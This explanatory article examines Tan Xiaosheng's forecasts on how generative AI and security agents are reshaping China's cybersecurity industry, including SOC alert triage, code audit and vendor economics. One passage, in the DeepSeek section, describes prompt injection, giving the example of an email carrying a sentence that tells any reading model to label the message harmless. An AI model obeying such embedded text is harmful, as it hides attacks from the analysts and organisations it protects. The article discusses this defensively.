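# Tan Xiaosheng on how generative AI and large models will reshape China's cybersecurity industry

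## Tan Xiaosheng and the industry he comments on

Tan Xiaosheng (谭晓生) is a Chinese cybersecurity executive who founded and chairs Saibo Yingjie (赛博英杰), a company in Beijing. He also comments publicly on his industry, including on how generative AI (software that produces text, code or images on request) is changing it. That software runs on large models (大模型), neural networks that can do many different tasks because they have learned from very broad data. How much weight his forecasts deserve depends partly on his career and present business, and partly on how Chinese security companies make money, because a technology that saves engineers' time is worth more to some companies than to others.

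According to IEEE TEMS's *Xiaosheng Tan / Founder and CEO*, a speaker biography for a 2019 conference, Tan worked on anti-virus software and disk copy protection, and joined the internet industry in 2003. He directed technology development at 3721.com, an early Chinese web-navigation company, and then at Yahoo China, where he became chief technology officer. He was later chief operating officer and chief technology officer of MySpace China, and moved to Qihoo 360, a security company, in 2009. There he worked on cloud infrastructure, information security and search engineering, and rose to technology president and chief security officer. He also served as a special consultant to the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry, and as deputy secretary-general of the China Computer Federation, a professional society.

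He had left Qihoo 360 by 2019. The biography already lists him as founder, chairman and chief executive of "Beijing Genius Cyber Tech", evidently the English name of Saibo Yingjie. *北京赛博英杰科技创始人谭晓生：AI正重塑网安产业* (石, 2026), a National Business Daily report on an interview Tan gave in Chengdu in September 2026, still calls him founder and chairman.

Qihoo 360, founded in 2005, was a good place to learn security engineering at scale. In 2019, South China Morning Post's *Qihoo 360, China’s biggest cybersecurity firm, wants to become China’s cyberwarfare defender* described it as the country's largest cybersecurity company, with the most popular anti-virus program. World Economic Forum's *Qihoo 360 Technology Co. (Qihoo 360)* put its monthly users at 339 million in January 2011, or 85.8% of Chinese internet users. Those users mostly did not pay for security, and the company earned its money mainly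 from online advertising and other internet services. It did have a subsidiary for corporate customers, Qi An Xin (奇安信), until co-founder Qi Xiangdong separated that business from the group in April 2019, as Ye and Zhao (2019) reported in *Spat Grows Between Internet Security-Firm Bigwigs*. Tan's record is therefore strong evidence that he understands what security technology can do, but weaker evidence that he can predict what a ministry or a bank will pay for.

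His move from a large technology company to his own firm was common. Margin Research's *The Chinese Private Sector Cyber Landscape* (2022) found that engineers and researchers were increasingly using what they had learned at such companies to start security firms. Some of the new firms kept close ties to the older ones. For example, Qihoo 360 backed the research firm Pangu Lab in its early days, and Pangu Lab has also worked closely with Qi An Xin.

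It is much less clear what Saibo Yingjie sells or to whom, as neither the 2019 biography nor the 2026 interview names a product or a customer. This matters because Tan speaks up for small specialist teams. If his company advises, trains or invests in security start-ups, it would gain from officials and investors believing him, and he would have an interest in his own forecasts. The heads of large vendors have interests too. GMT8 Press' *Qi Xiangdong* (2026) reported (though it misnamed his company as Qihoo 360) that Qi, who chairs Qi An Xin, told a Beijing security conference in June 2026 that innovative leading vendors would benefit most from AI.

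### How Chinese security companies earn money

A standard product is one that a company develops once and sells many times, such as a firewall, an anti-virus licence or a monitoring platform. Each further sale costs the vendor little. But Tan said in the 2026 interview that a standard product often falls short of what a particular customer needs, and that "what really solves the user's problem is often a product plus services". The services can include installing and tuning the product, testing the customer's defences, watching its network and investigating whatever turns up. This work takes engineers' time, so a vendor that doubles its service customers needs nearly twice the staff unless it finds a way to do the work faster.

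The most important customers are government bodies, state-owned companies and financial institutions. 360 Digital Security Group, the part of Tan's old employer that serves organisations, advertises cooperation with 90% of ministries, 80% of the large state-owned companies under central government and 95% of large financial institutions. These are the vendor's own numbers, and "cooperation" could mean anything from a core contract to a small one, but they do show where the company thinks its market is. Song's *Chinese IT security firm 360 plans bold moves into enterprise-level security software* reported that founder Zhou Hongyi told staff the company, which had become famous for free anti-virus software, would go after government and corporate customers and try to invest in 50 or even more than 100 companies in the field. Large and small vendors are therefore less separate than they look,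 since a small firm may have a large one among its shareholders.

Much of this demand comes from the law. Under China's Multi-Level Protection Scheme, organisations grade their computer systems by the harm that a failure or breach would do, and take on heavier duties for the higher grades. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers, the scheme supports extra obligations for critical information infrastructure (roughly what other countries call critical infrastructure) and for "important data", which could endanger national security, the economy or public health if compromised. The requirements became more detailed in 2025. Organisations must now, according to the guide, survey the data they hold, file with the authorities under the scheme, identify and deal with risks and vulnerabilities, and draw up a protection plan. Banks and insurers have had separate data-security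 measures since December 2024, and the central bank's measures took effect in June 2025.

A legal duty creates dependable customers, but an organisation that buys a product to pass an inspection may care less about how many attackers it catches than about whether the inspector accepts it. Better detection therefore does not automatically mean more sales. The law also restricts vendors. Yin, Deng and colleagues explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that specialised security products need certification or testing before sale, and that the authorities can halt sales and confiscate the gains of a vendor that does not comply. The cost of certification is a heavier burden for a company with one small product than for a company with fifty established ones. A specialist who sells services around another company's certified product may avoid that cost altogether.

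Regulators enforce these duties with penalties. Mordor Intelligence's *China Cybersecurity*, a commercial market study, counts 786 administrative penalties for data-security violations in 2024, 32% more than the year before. According to the study, this has turned encryption, logging and data classification tools (which label an organisation's data by type and sensitivity) from optional purchases into required ones. It also reports that banks, hospitals and telecoms companies are signing multi-year contracts for outside firms to manage their security. The government also steers what vendors develop. In July 2021 the industry ministry gave the public four days to comment on a draft plan for the sector, MIIT's *Open Solicitation of Opinions on the Three-Year Action Plan* (2021), which listed the security technologies that the ministry wanted Chinese companies to pursue.

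Mordor Intelligence forecasts that China's cybersecurity market will grow from US$16.75 billion in 2025 to US$19.91 billion in 2026, counting products and services, both on-premises and cloud, for buyers of every size. This is a rough estimate. *2025年中国网络安全产业运行状况与用户行为调查数据*, from the Chinese research firm iiMedia, forecasts 83.59 billion yuan for 2026, which is only US$12 billion at about seven yuan to the dollar. The firms' disagreement about growth matters more for judging AI's effect. Mordor Intelligence's figures imply growth of 19% in 2026, while iiMedia's imply about 6%, down from an average of more than 8% a year between 2020 and 2024. If iiMedia is right, a vendor that wants to grow quickly has to take business from its competitors or lower its costs. On either estimate, the market is much smaller than the American one, which Qi put at twelve times the size of China's in his June 2026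 speech.

### From a suspicious login to a response

Most hopes for AI in security operations concern a fairly routine sequence of work. Suppose an accountant at a state-owned power company logs in with the correct password at three in the morning from a city where he has never worked. The login server records the event, and a monitoring product checks the record against a rule for logins from an unfamiliar place at an unusual hour. The record matches, so the product raises an alert, a warning that some activity may be an attack.

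A large organisation runs many such products, often with one built on top of another. Fortune (2018) described one from the start-up Awake Security that analyses the traffic into and out of a company's network. It works as an add-on to event-logging software from firms such as Splunk and IBM, and helps analysts spot anomalies and act on them. The alerts from all these products go to the security operations centre (SOC), the team and software that investigate them and respond.

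An analyst in the SOC opens the alert about the accountant. She looks up where he has logged in before and whether the company issued the laptop he is using. Then she checks what the account did next. There is probably nothing wrong if it opened the same spreadsheet as every other week, but there probably is a problem if it copied the payroll database and tried to create a new administrator. She may also call him.

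If he is at a hotel on a business trip, the alert was a false positive, meaning that it flagged something harmless. She closes it and may adjust the rule to allow for business travel. If he is at home, somebody else has his password. She locks the account, ends the open session and has him change his password, then searches the logs for other accounts the intruder may have reached. Afterwards she writes up the incident. The pseudonymous developer 安全风信子 (2025), in *大模型在安全运营与威胁检测中的应用*, defines security operations much more broadly, in a way that includes repairing vulnerabilities, compliance work and reporting to management.

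One alert like this is easy to handle, but analysts can get too many of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 100,000 logins a day, ten of them by attackers. Its rule catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless logins. That 1% produces about 1,000 false alerts, so the analysts face about 1,009 alerts a day, of which fewer than one in a hundred are real. At five minutes each, the alerts take about 84 hours a day to check, which is full-time work for more than ten people. The company can tighten the rule to halve the false alerts, but a tighter rule will usually miss more attackers too. If the analysts hurry instead, they are likely to close some of the nine real alerts by mistake.

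Descriptions of actual SOCs fit this picture but include few measurements. In the 2026 interview, Tan said that engineers used to analyse alerts one by one. 安全风信子 writes that alert numbers are growing exponentially and that analysts are under great pressure. The conference abstract *A Dynamic LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Network Security Operations* (2026) describes similar problems at large scientific facilities, with huge volumes of data, complex alarms and slow manual work. All three sources recommend AI as a remedy, so they have some reason to exaggerate the problems with the old way of working. But the arithmetic does not depend on them. Wherever attacks are rare among ordinary events, even an accurate detector will produce mostly false positives.

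### What a large model adds

AI in security is much older than ChatGPT. NSFOCUS, a Chinese vendor, dates its first commercial security product based on machine learning to 2009, and it turned to large language models in 2023. Before large models, security software relied mainly on fixed rules and narrow classifiers. A rule is a condition written by an engineer, like the one about place and hour. A classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort items in one way, such as into malicious and harmless files. Both run quickly and need little computing power, but neither can take the accountant's login record, the odd email he received the day before and the script that ran afterwards, and explain in plain language how they fit together. A large model can, because it handles all three as text. A security model is a large model trained or adapted for such work. An early example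 is *SecGPT*, which 云起无垠 made openly available in 2023. The company offers it for explaining software flaws and suggesting repairs, reconstructing an attacker's path from logs, working out what a suspicious command does and answering analysts' questions. However, a large model can give a fluent explanation that is wrong, and engineers can't inspect it as they can a rule, which they can read to know exactly when it will produce an alert.

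If a model only explains an alert, the analyst still has to look things up and act. An agent is a system in which a model calls tools and carries out several steps towards a goal. Given the alert about the accountant, an agent could query his login history, check the laptop against the company's inventory, read the record of what the account did next, then close the alert or lock the account. An analyst who reads a mistaken explanation can notice the mistake before acting on it. If an agent has permission to act alone, the same mistake locks an innocent accountant out of his work, or leaves an intruder inside the payroll system with the alert closed.

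## 2023 to 2025: large models as assistants to security analysts

Searches under Tan's name found no dated statement by him about large models from between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the end of 2025. Vendors' announcements show that Chinese security companies in those years were mostly selling assistants, models that explain an alert and leave the decision to an analyst. This was an earlier stage than the autonomous action Tan described in 2026.

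NSFOCUS launched its security model in September 2023. According to China Daily's *NSFocus harnesses AI to bolster network security* (2023), the company wanted to make security operations more efficient and fend off potential risks. By February 2024, NSFOCUS's *NSFGPT* was advertising the product as a "decision support system" for security operations, detection and response, attack-and-defence exercises and answering questions. Qi An Xin said in 2024 that its QAX-GPT came close to a mid-level expert at investigating alerts. Qihoo 360's security model consisted of six sub-models for different areas. Its founder, Zhou Hongyi, expected AI to help analyse vast amounts of data, respond quickly, trace attacks and make up for the shortage of experts, China Daily reported in August 2024.

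### How an assistant handles an alert

In the accountant's case, the monitoring product passes the alert to the assistant, along with the account, time, place and laptop involved. The model's training data doesn't show where this man usually logs in, so the software around it first retrieves related records, such as his earlier logins, the company's list of laptops and whatever the account opened afterwards. The model reads all of this and drafts an explanation that gives a verdict, the evidence for it and a suggested next step, such as locking the account. An analyst compares the draft with the records and approves, corrects or rejects it, and the account stays unchanged until she approves the draft.

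The quality of the draft depends on what the search retrieves. If the search misses the accountant's hotel booking, the model may write a convincing account of a break-in that never happened.

In the earlier illustration, checking a day's alerts took 84 hours at five minutes each. If an analyst can read and approve a draft in one minute, the total falls to about 17 hours, which is work for two or three people. But only nine of the roughly 1,000 alerts are real, so an analyst who approves every "harmless" verdict without reading it will be right almost every time, while letting through every attack the model mislabeled as harmless. The time saved therefore depends on how carefully analysts still read the drafts, and they have little reason to read carefully after the first few hundred correct ones.

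In a 2024 survey by 451 Research, respondents estimated that they could not investigate 43% of their alerts (S&P Global, 2025). If these estimates are roughly right, an assistant might mainly help some SOCs look at alerts they used to ignore, without reducing staff.

### What the vendors' figures measure

The boldest claim came from Qi Xiangdong of Qi An Xin, who said in November 2024 that a single AI-powered robot now did the work of 60 top-tier analysts, as China Daily reported. This is the vendor's own figure, and it is hard to reconcile with the "mid-level expert" rating unless it refers to the volume of work. At five minutes an alert, 60 analysts would get through 5,760 alerts in an eight-hour day. Many copies of a program running around the clock could match that even if their judgments were poor. A buyer would learn more from how many real attacks the robot dismissed and how many harmless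 events it escalated.

Some detection systems produce far more alerts than even sixty analysts could investigate. *赛博无间道* (脑极体, 2026) quotes an NSFOCUS expert who described about a million automated alerts a day, of which more than 99% were normal business traffic and perhaps 0.01%, or around a hundred, were real attacks. At that volume, 5,760 investigations would cover about 0.6% of the alerts. The expert compared using a large model on the harmless 99% to delivering parcels by aircraft carrier. Large models are also slower than small ones, which is a problem when an attack can do its damage within seconds. NSFOCUS and other leading vendors have therefore kept developing small models to sort the alerts first. The large model is then useful for the few alerts that are hard to explain, but any attacks the small model wrongly discards never reach it.

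Gartner, a research and consulting firm, was cautious about the whole product category. Its *预测2024:人工智能与网络安全* (2024) found that most generative AI features in security products only added a natural-language interface to an existing product. This was convenient for analysts, who could type a question instead of writing a database query, but it didn't make the product better at detecting attacks. Gartner expected AI to disappoint in the short term but have a lasting positive effect on security. It noted that past attempts to fully automate complex security work had rarely succeeded, and advised buyers to introduce the technology over several years, weigh efficiency gains against the cost of deployment, and prioritize tools that help staff over those that only automate tasks.

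### Qi Xiangdong's three conditions

Qi himself thought that a model alone would not be enough. In his keynote at the Beijing Cyber Security Conference in June 2024, he named three conditions for "AI-driven security": high-quality data, systematic construction of an organisation's defences, and common standards. According to Qi An Xin's magazine, 奇安信 (2024), he argued that good AI depends on good data, that a systematic set of defences gives AI a platform on which to work effectively, and that common standards remove obstacles to using it across the whole system. He considered all three indispensable for organisations to respond to attacks in real time.

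The accountant's case shows why this is plausible, because the assistant could fail there in three ways that a better model would not fix. If the company has kept no login history, the assistant has nothing to compare the strange login with. If nobody has connected the payroll database to the SOC, the assistant can't detect that the account copied it. And if two products record the same account under different names, the software may not link the login to the copying.

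Qi's conditions also suit Qi An Xin, since a customer who accepts them has a reason to buy a set of connected products from a large vendor. The magazine's writer went further and forecast that large companies would increasingly dominate the industry. Qi may still be right about data and connections, but a customer could meet his conditions with products from several vendors if the standards were good enough.

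### DeepSeek

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with capable models that were cheap and open for others to run. Qi told the Global Times that they would help hugely expand the use of large models at relatively low cost (*DeepSeek shakes West’s dominance over AI devt*, 2025). All competing security vendors, including those too small to train a strong general model, now had access to one.

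NSFOCUS's security laboratory tested DeepSeek-R1 on analysing alerts. It reported that R1 covered more alerts than the company's own product, NSFGPT, but had a high false-alarm rate and needed a lot of computing power. The coverage result is fairly credible, because a vendor has little reason to publish a result that favours a free alternative to its product. But a model can easily cover more alerts if it is allowed to raise more false alarms, as with the login rule. On this evidence, R1 was a promising base for a security product, but a vendor still had to reduce its false alarms and the computing power it needed.

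DeepSeek also gave vendors something new to protect, as government bodies and state-owned companies rushed to install large models. 奇安信 (2025) warned that 88.9% of privately deployed models were open to anyone on the internet without a login. Strangers could use them, possibly steal data, or even delete the model files. The figure comes from Qi An Xin's own platform for mapping internet assets. Such platforms find only systems reachable from outside, so the share among all private deployments, including those on closed internal networks, is probably much lower. Qi An Xin also had an interest in the warning. At the June 2024 conference, it had already launched an initiative on the safe development of AI with more than 60 technology companies, including Lenovo and ZTE (China Daily, 2024). In his keynote a year later, Qi focused on escalating AI-driven threats and called on the industry to "reshape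 endogenous security systems", meaning protection built into an organisation's systems from the start (Li, 2025, *Exploring Pathways for Cybersecurity Industry in AI Era*).

The magazine cited tests in which DeepSeek failed 86% of the time against prompt injection, an attack that uses carefully worded input to make a model reveal hidden information or do something unauthorised. This weakness matters for security assistants because they have to read text that attackers wrote, such as suspicious emails and scripts, while an office chatbot mostly reads what employees type. An attacker could put a sentence in the email to the accountant telling any model that reads it to report the message as harmless. The analyst who approves the draft may still catch this if she opens the email herself.

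## 2026: which security products change, and how far operations can be automated

On 15 September 2026, at a forum in Chengdu during China's annual cybersecurity publicity week, Tan told reporters that generative AI had brought "the biggest impact on the cybersecurity industry in the past 40 years". In 石's paraphrase, AI is moving from "assisted suggestions" to "autonomous execution" and has begun to call tools, reach verdicts and take part in the response to an attack. Tan's examples were source-code security audit, email security, data classification and grading, and security operations. He said AI could overturn some products outright, and that the less affected ones would still improve.

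The reported interview gives no error rates or share of alerts handled automatically, and Tan did not say which of his examples he considered overturned. Searches under his name found no other statement by him about products in 2026. Forty years covers nearly the whole history of commercial anti-virus software, so he was ranking generative AI above the arrival of the internet and cloud computing. That claim is too broad to test, but his narrower claims that AI products make fewer mistakes and that software can now finish handling some alerts alone are testable.

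Others in the industry had already described the same shift. The Chinese market researcher 数说安全 (2026) subtitled its April report *AI重塑网络安全* "from security assistants to security agents". Quan Xiaowen, who chairs the vendor 盛邦安全, went further than Tan in November. He told 刘 (2026), in *乌镇声音｜权小文*, that AI was overturning security, not improving it. He said a vulnerability scan that once took a team of researchers now takes one instruction to an agent, and people who know nothing about security can run it. But somebody still has to decide which of the reported flaws are real, and a beginner would struggle to do that. Quan also thought the advantage would pass to companies with years of accumulated security data, which would favor established vendors like his own.

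Xinhua's *人工智能重塑网络安全治理格局* (2026) described vendors improving the products they already sold by building models and agents into them. Its example was NSFOCUS's AI-PTS 2.0, which imitates an attacker to find weaknesses in a customer's systems.

### Code audit, email security and data classification

Suppose the power company's payroll website has a box for looking up an employee by name, and the program inserts whatever the user types into a database query. If it does this carelessly, an attacker can type database code instead of a name, and the database may return everyone's salary. A conventional code scanner looks for such flaws by tracing the user's input through the program, and issues a warning if the input can reach the query.

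Programmers often make the input safe along that path, for example with a function that rejects everything except letters. A scanner with no rule for the function will still issue its warning. Tan said that code audits used to produce many false positives, and this is one way they arise. A large model can read the function, work out what it lets through, and confirm or dismiss the warning. But it can also dismiss a real flaw if the function removes most dangerous characters but misses one, and the model relies on the function's reassuring name.

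Investors seem to have expected a large effect on this kind of product. The share prices of major American security companies fell when Anthropic released Claude Code Security as a limited preview for business customers in February 2026, according to NSFOCUS's *Insights into Claude Code Security*. The fall shows what investors feared, but it doesn't measure how many flaws the tool finds. In China, China Southern Power Grid's own security product detects more than 92% of vulnerabilities, according to 熊 (2026), in *读懂2.8秒里的智能时代网络安全“攻防战”*, but the article does not explain how the company measured this. A detection rate can only be calculated against known flaws, so it leaves out any that nobody has discovered.

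Email filters traditionally check a message's sender, links and attachments against fixed rules and lists of known threats. Suppose an attacker takes over the mailbox of one of the power company's suppliers. He tells the accountant that the supplier has changed banks and asks him to pay Friday's invoice into the new account. A conventional filter would probably not flag the email, because the sender's address is genuine and there are no links or attachments.

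A model can also assess the request itself by detecting the new bank details and the deadline, and comparing the wording with the supplier's earlier emails. But suppliers sometimes do change banks, and the text alone can't show whether the request is genuine. A sensible product would hold the message until someone phoned the supplier on a number the company already had. Tan named email security as an example, but the interview does not specify what AI had improved about it.

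Data classification is difficult for a different reason, which is the amount of work. Suppose a database has a column called "amt" with numbers between 8,000 and 30,000. These could be salaries, which need strong protection, or office furniture prices, which probably don't. A rule that looks only at the numbers can't distinguish the two. A model can read the column's name, a sample of its contents and context such as the table's title and a neighbouring column of employee numbers. It then labels the column as salary data and proposes a grade.

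Tan said that this work used to take a long time. If a company has 50,000 columns and an employee needs two minutes for each, the job takes about 208 eight-hour days. If a model labels all of them and the employee checks only the tenth it flags as doubtful, the job takes about 21 days. The saving depends on the model flagging the right columns, because nobody will check a salary column that it has mislabelled with high confidence.

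Data classification may be the easiest of these jobs to automate, because the columns stay in place while someone corrects their labels, and usually nobody is trying to disguise them. *人工智能大模型赋能网络与数据安全* (2025), a paper on the vendor 安恒信息's security model, claims a "disruptive breakthrough" in data security, though its abstract gives no figures.

### Inside an AI SOC

Tan's most ambitious claim was about the AI SOC, a security operations platform in which models investigate alerts and handle some of them without an analyst. The table follows the accountant's strange login through such a platform and lists Tan's claims beside each step, as paraphrased in the interview.

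| Step | What the software does | Tan's claim in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Merge duplicates | Combines three products' alerts about the same login into one | AI takes part in reducing alert noise |
| Gather context | Retrieves his earlier logins, the laptop inventory and any hotel booking | AI in general has begun to call tools |
| Judge | Decides whether the evidence fits a business trip or a stolen password | AI takes part in reaching the verdict |
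| Act or pass on | Closes the alert, locks the account or sends the case to an analyst | AI completes the handling of a considerable share of alerts |
| Record | Saves the evidence, the verdict and the action | Not mentioned |

In Tan's account, AI "takes part" in reducing noise and reaching verdicts in the SOC, but finishes the job alone only for some alerts. His phrase "a considerable share" could mean 30% of alerts or 95%. Engineers work alongside the software, spending less time on repetitive operations and more on complex judgments.

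*CORTEX* (2025) divides an investigation among several agents, so that no single model has to interpret the logs, retrieve the context and decide. In the paper's experiments, this substantially reduced false positives compared with a single agent.

The riskiest step is the one where the software acts. Huang Dianzhong, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, raised the same danger at the Chengdu forum. 石 reported that the industry has to settle which data an agent may read, which operations need authorisation, and whether people can trace and reverse its mistakes. An administrator can unlock the accountant's account in a minute, but if an agent wrongly disconnects a server that controls a substation, reconnecting it may not undo the damage. A power company could reasonably let software lock accounts but require a person's approval before it acts on the server. Huang also wanted developers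 to train and test agents in realistic simulations, because a production system can't tolerate repeated dangerous mistakes.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 100 are real attacks and 9,900 are false positives. Its AI system correctly closes 90% of the false positives, leaving 990, and wrongly closes 2% of the real alerts, leaving 98. The analysts see 1,088 alerts instead of 10,000, but they never see two of the real attacks.

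At five minutes an alert, the analysts' work falls from 833 hours a day to about 91, and 9% of the alerts in their queue are real, up from 1%. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the two missing alerts. If they belong to break-ins that also triggered other alerts, the analysts may still catch the intruders, but one of them may be the only sign that somebody is copying the payroll database.

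The example also shows why a single accuracy figure can mislead. This system is right on about 90% of alerts, while a program that closed every alert unread would be right on 99%. 熊 reports 96.8% alert accuracy for the Southern Power Grid product. If that is the share of all decisions that were correct, either a very good system or a useless one could reach it. If it is the share of the product's alerts that turned out to be real, it is impressive, but it excludes attacks that raised no alert.

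Researchers therefore often report missed attacks separately. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) uses "high-risk recall", the share of truly high-risk and critical alerts that a model identifies. It notes that missing even one critical threat can lead to a breach. A system tested on one mix of alerts may also leave analysts with a very different queue on another. About 65% of the alerts in the 2025 study were low-risk, whereas *CORTEX* cites research that found false-positive rates approaching 99% in real SOCs, and industry reports of only 40–45%.

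### How many attacks the models dismiss

The most encouraging results come from *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), which tested four models on alerts from two existing datasets. One dataset had 50 real alerts and 50 false ones. GPT-5 identified 48 of the real alerts and dismissed all the false ones, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet identified all the real alerts and dismissed 46 of the false ones. On the other dataset, Claude identified four of five real alerts and dismissed 27 of 30 false ones.

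These are small samples. A model that truly misses 6% of attacks would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching 50 in a row, so Claude's perfect score does not establish the 2% miss rate in the worked example. One miss in five gives almost no information about the rate. Half of the alerts in the larger sample were also real, whereas real alerts are rare in most SOCs.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) made the task harder by including events in its two-day test runs that can make innocent behaviour look suspicious, such as a reorganisation, a holiday and the launch of a new service. For each alert, the model read up to 25 of the underlying events and details such as the employee's role, team and usual hours. It closed about 90% of the false positives, cutting them from 32.7 a day to about three, almost exactly the benefit assumed in the worked example.

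The model closed real alerts at a much higher rate than the worked example assumes. It was given 59 alerts that contained part of an attack, and it closed between 21 and 31 of them. One attack can raise several alerts, so some of these attacks still reached an analyst, but analysts received no alerts for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the system had detected. The share of all attacks that reached an analyst fell from 53% to between 30% and 37%. At this rate, the SOC in the worked example would miss 36 to 53 real alerts a day instead of two.

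A third study suggests that much of the problem lies in how the model investigates. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compared five existing approaches on 1,247 alerts, all using GPT-4.1 with access to the same evidence. The approach with the best balance of false alarms and misses still missed 40.4% of the attacks. After studying where the investigations went wrong, the researchers built their own system, AIDA, which used the same model and missed 3.1% of the attacks (seven of roughly 226). About 95% of the alerts it called attacks were real.

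So changing the procedure, without using a better model, cut the misses by more than 90%. GPT-4.1 was also an old model by October 2026, and a newer one might do better still. But the researchers tested AIDA on the same 1,247 alerts they had used to study the earlier failures, and an unfamiliar company's network would probably be harder. We can't assume a 3.1% miss rate for the AI SOCs Tan was describing, because a commercial product might investigate as carefully as AIDA or as badly as the systems it beat.

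Cost is a smaller obstacle. AIDA averaged 4.3 tool calls, 12.7 seconds and about $0.109 per alert. At 10,000 alerts a day, that is about $1,090, far less than paying analysts for 833 hours. One of the older approaches cost about the same but performed much worse, so price isn't a reliable guide to quality.

These results support Tan's view of how much work AI can remove. They give much weaker support to letting it close alerts unsupervised, at least until an SOC has measured how many attacks its own system dismisses. This is hard to measure with spot checks. In the worked example, the system closes 8,912 alerts a day, two of which are real. An analyst who rechecked 100 of these at random every day would find a real one about once every 45 days. The SOC would learn faster by staging harmless attacks on its own network and counting how many the system dismisses.

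It would also have to keep its analysts in practice. Gartner warned in January 2026 that automating an SOC could erode analysts' skills and make them rely too much on AI. An analyst who no longer investigates ordinary logins may be slower to notice what is odd about a difficult one.

### Repairs still take weeks

An SOC that handled every alert correctly would still leave many of the flaws that attackers use unrepaired. Yang Xiaoning, Huawei's global cybersecurity officer, raised this problem at a forum on 14 September 2026, the day before Tan spoke. He said that attackers and defenders now compete on a timescale of hours, but the industry takes about 43 days on average to repair a high-risk flaw (崔 and 王, 2026, *从被动防御向主动协同、智能防御转变*).

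Yang gave no source for the figure, but it matches one in the 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report by the American telecoms company Verizon, which found that repair times had risen from 32 days to 43. If Yang took it from there, it does not specifically measure Chinese companies. Summaries of the Verizon report also disagree about what the figure measures. The security company Tenable calls it the median time to patch, while CIS's *Security Stagflation* calls it the mean time to full resolution. A few forgotten servers can raise a mean considerably without moving the median, so the 43 days are best read as a rough sign that repairs take weeks.

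Repairs take this long partly because, after a flaw is found, somebody has to identify every affected system and its owner, obtain or write a fix, and test that it doesn't break anything. A power company may then have to wait for a maintenance period before it can restart the equipment. If an AI SOC cuts the response to an alert from four hours to ten minutes, it may well stop a particular intruder before he reaches the payroll database. But if the flaw he used stays open for 43 days, other attackers still have more than 1,000 hours to try it. Until the flaw is fixed, the SOC can sometimes block the traffic that exploits it.

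Attackers also have AI, and Zhu Wenlei, who heads the Chinese security company Chaitin, told the same forum as Yang that they might use it to combine finding flaws and finding targets in one automated process, with many agents working around the clock. In the breaches that Verizon studied, software vulnerabilities were already the most common way in, at 31%, according to Tenable.

Better code audits could shorten repairs a little by reducing the time developers waste on false positives, but they could also give developers more real flaws to repair. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, reported one industry veteran's view that the real problem was fixing flaws, not finding them. According to CIS, the typical organisation in Verizon's data already faced about 50% more critical vulnerabilities than a year earlier. If a team can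 repair 20 flaws a month and an AI audit raises the number it receives from 20 to 30, its backlog grows by ten a month, even if every warning is correct.

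## 2026: what happens to vendors and security jobs

Tan's forecast about vendors starts from customer needs that a standard product can meet only with services added. For example, a power company with a growing backlog of security flaws needs somebody to work through it, which another scanner won't do. In 石's paraphrase, AI gives vendors a chance to deliver those services more cheaply and efficiently. Tan concluded that small specialist teams should combine existing products with their own experience and AI to solve problems in particular settings, rather than try to match large companies' standard products.

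### How cheaper services could help a small team

Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer costs 40,000 yuan a month and works 160 hours. Each customer takes 40 of those hours and pays 12,000 yuan, so she can serve four customers and bring in 48,000 yuan a month. If AI cuts the work to ten hours per customer, she can serve 16 and bring in 192,000 yuan. Three such engineers could then do work that used to take twelve.

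But competitors can use the same AI. If they cut their price to 3,000 yuan and she matches them, her 16 customers bring in 48,000 yuan again, and the customers get the whole saving. She also has to find twelve more customers who will let her into their networks. So Tan's argument holds only if customers have a reason to pay a specialist more than the going rate, and the best candidate is experience. An engineer who has spent ten years on power-grid systems knows which server she must never disconnect, which a competitor with the same model may not know.

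Tan judged a company's success by whether it solves real problems, makes a profit and keeps improving. After the price cut, the engineer in the example would stay profitable only if she found most of the extra customers. With her original four, she would bring in 12,000 yuan a month and lose 28,000.

### One-person companies and Chengdu

Tan said that today's AI is particularly useful to "super-individuals". He expected a few specialists working with AI to do some of the work that once required a larger team, and more one-person companies (OPCs) to appear in attack-and-defence work and professional services. A one-person company is legally a limited company with a single shareholder, either a person or another company, according to Chen Chengzheng's *OPC时代的法律合规与数据安全* (2026). It can have many employees, so a count of registrations would not show how many specialists work alone.

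Cities have introduced policies and funds for one-person companies (OPCs) in fields well beyond security, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Experts Map Out Survival Rules for OPCs* (2026). One founder in Beijing took two months to turn an idea into a tool that matches students with foreign universities, according to Huanqiu's *解锁智能创业新模式* (2026). A security specialist might write software just as quickly, but a bank still has to trust her with its logs. She also can't monitor its systems around the clock, and AI SOCs still dismiss too many real attacks to be left alone every night. The bank may want compensation after a breach. Qi An Xin lists such claims among its business risks, and a company with one specialist would be much less able to pay them.

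Tan proposed that firms use Chengdu as a "testing ground" to help build trust, proving their products and services with local customers before selling them nationally and eventually abroad. He did not see Chengdu as obviously a generation behind Shanghai or Shenzhen in ability, and thought its experienced practitioners and specialist firms could use AI to develop distinctive services. He also wanted policies that make it easier to set up and run a company, and more guidance on compliance.

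A small firm could use a successful trial at a Chengdu hospital as a reference when selling to other hospitals, but it would be less persuasive to a Shanghai bank with different systems and regulators. The local market may be difficult too. Qi An Xin's revenue in south-west China, which includes Chengdu, fell by 4.6% in 2025, and its gross margin there fell by 15 percentage points, more than in any other region.

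### The case for large vendors

Li Jianping, the editor-in-chief of Qi An Xin's magazine, made the opposite forecast in June 2024. He argued that small firms might have some innovative technology but would struggle without enough data, practical experience and computing power. He said large vendors had all three and could train more capable and general security models. He advised organisations above all to work with a large security company. Qi An Xin is itself a large security company and stands to benefit from this advice, but his reasons could still be right.

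The argument gained force in April 2026, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a general model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access only to 12 large technology companies and more than 40 organisations that run or maintain critical infrastructure. Shi Haoran, of the Central University of Finance and Economics, wrote in 中国电子报 (2026), an electronics industry newspaper, that leading Chinese vendors with their own security models would clearly benefit. Shi expected a few of them to take most of the market over the next three to five years, while small and medium-sized vendors unable to develop AI gradually disappeared.

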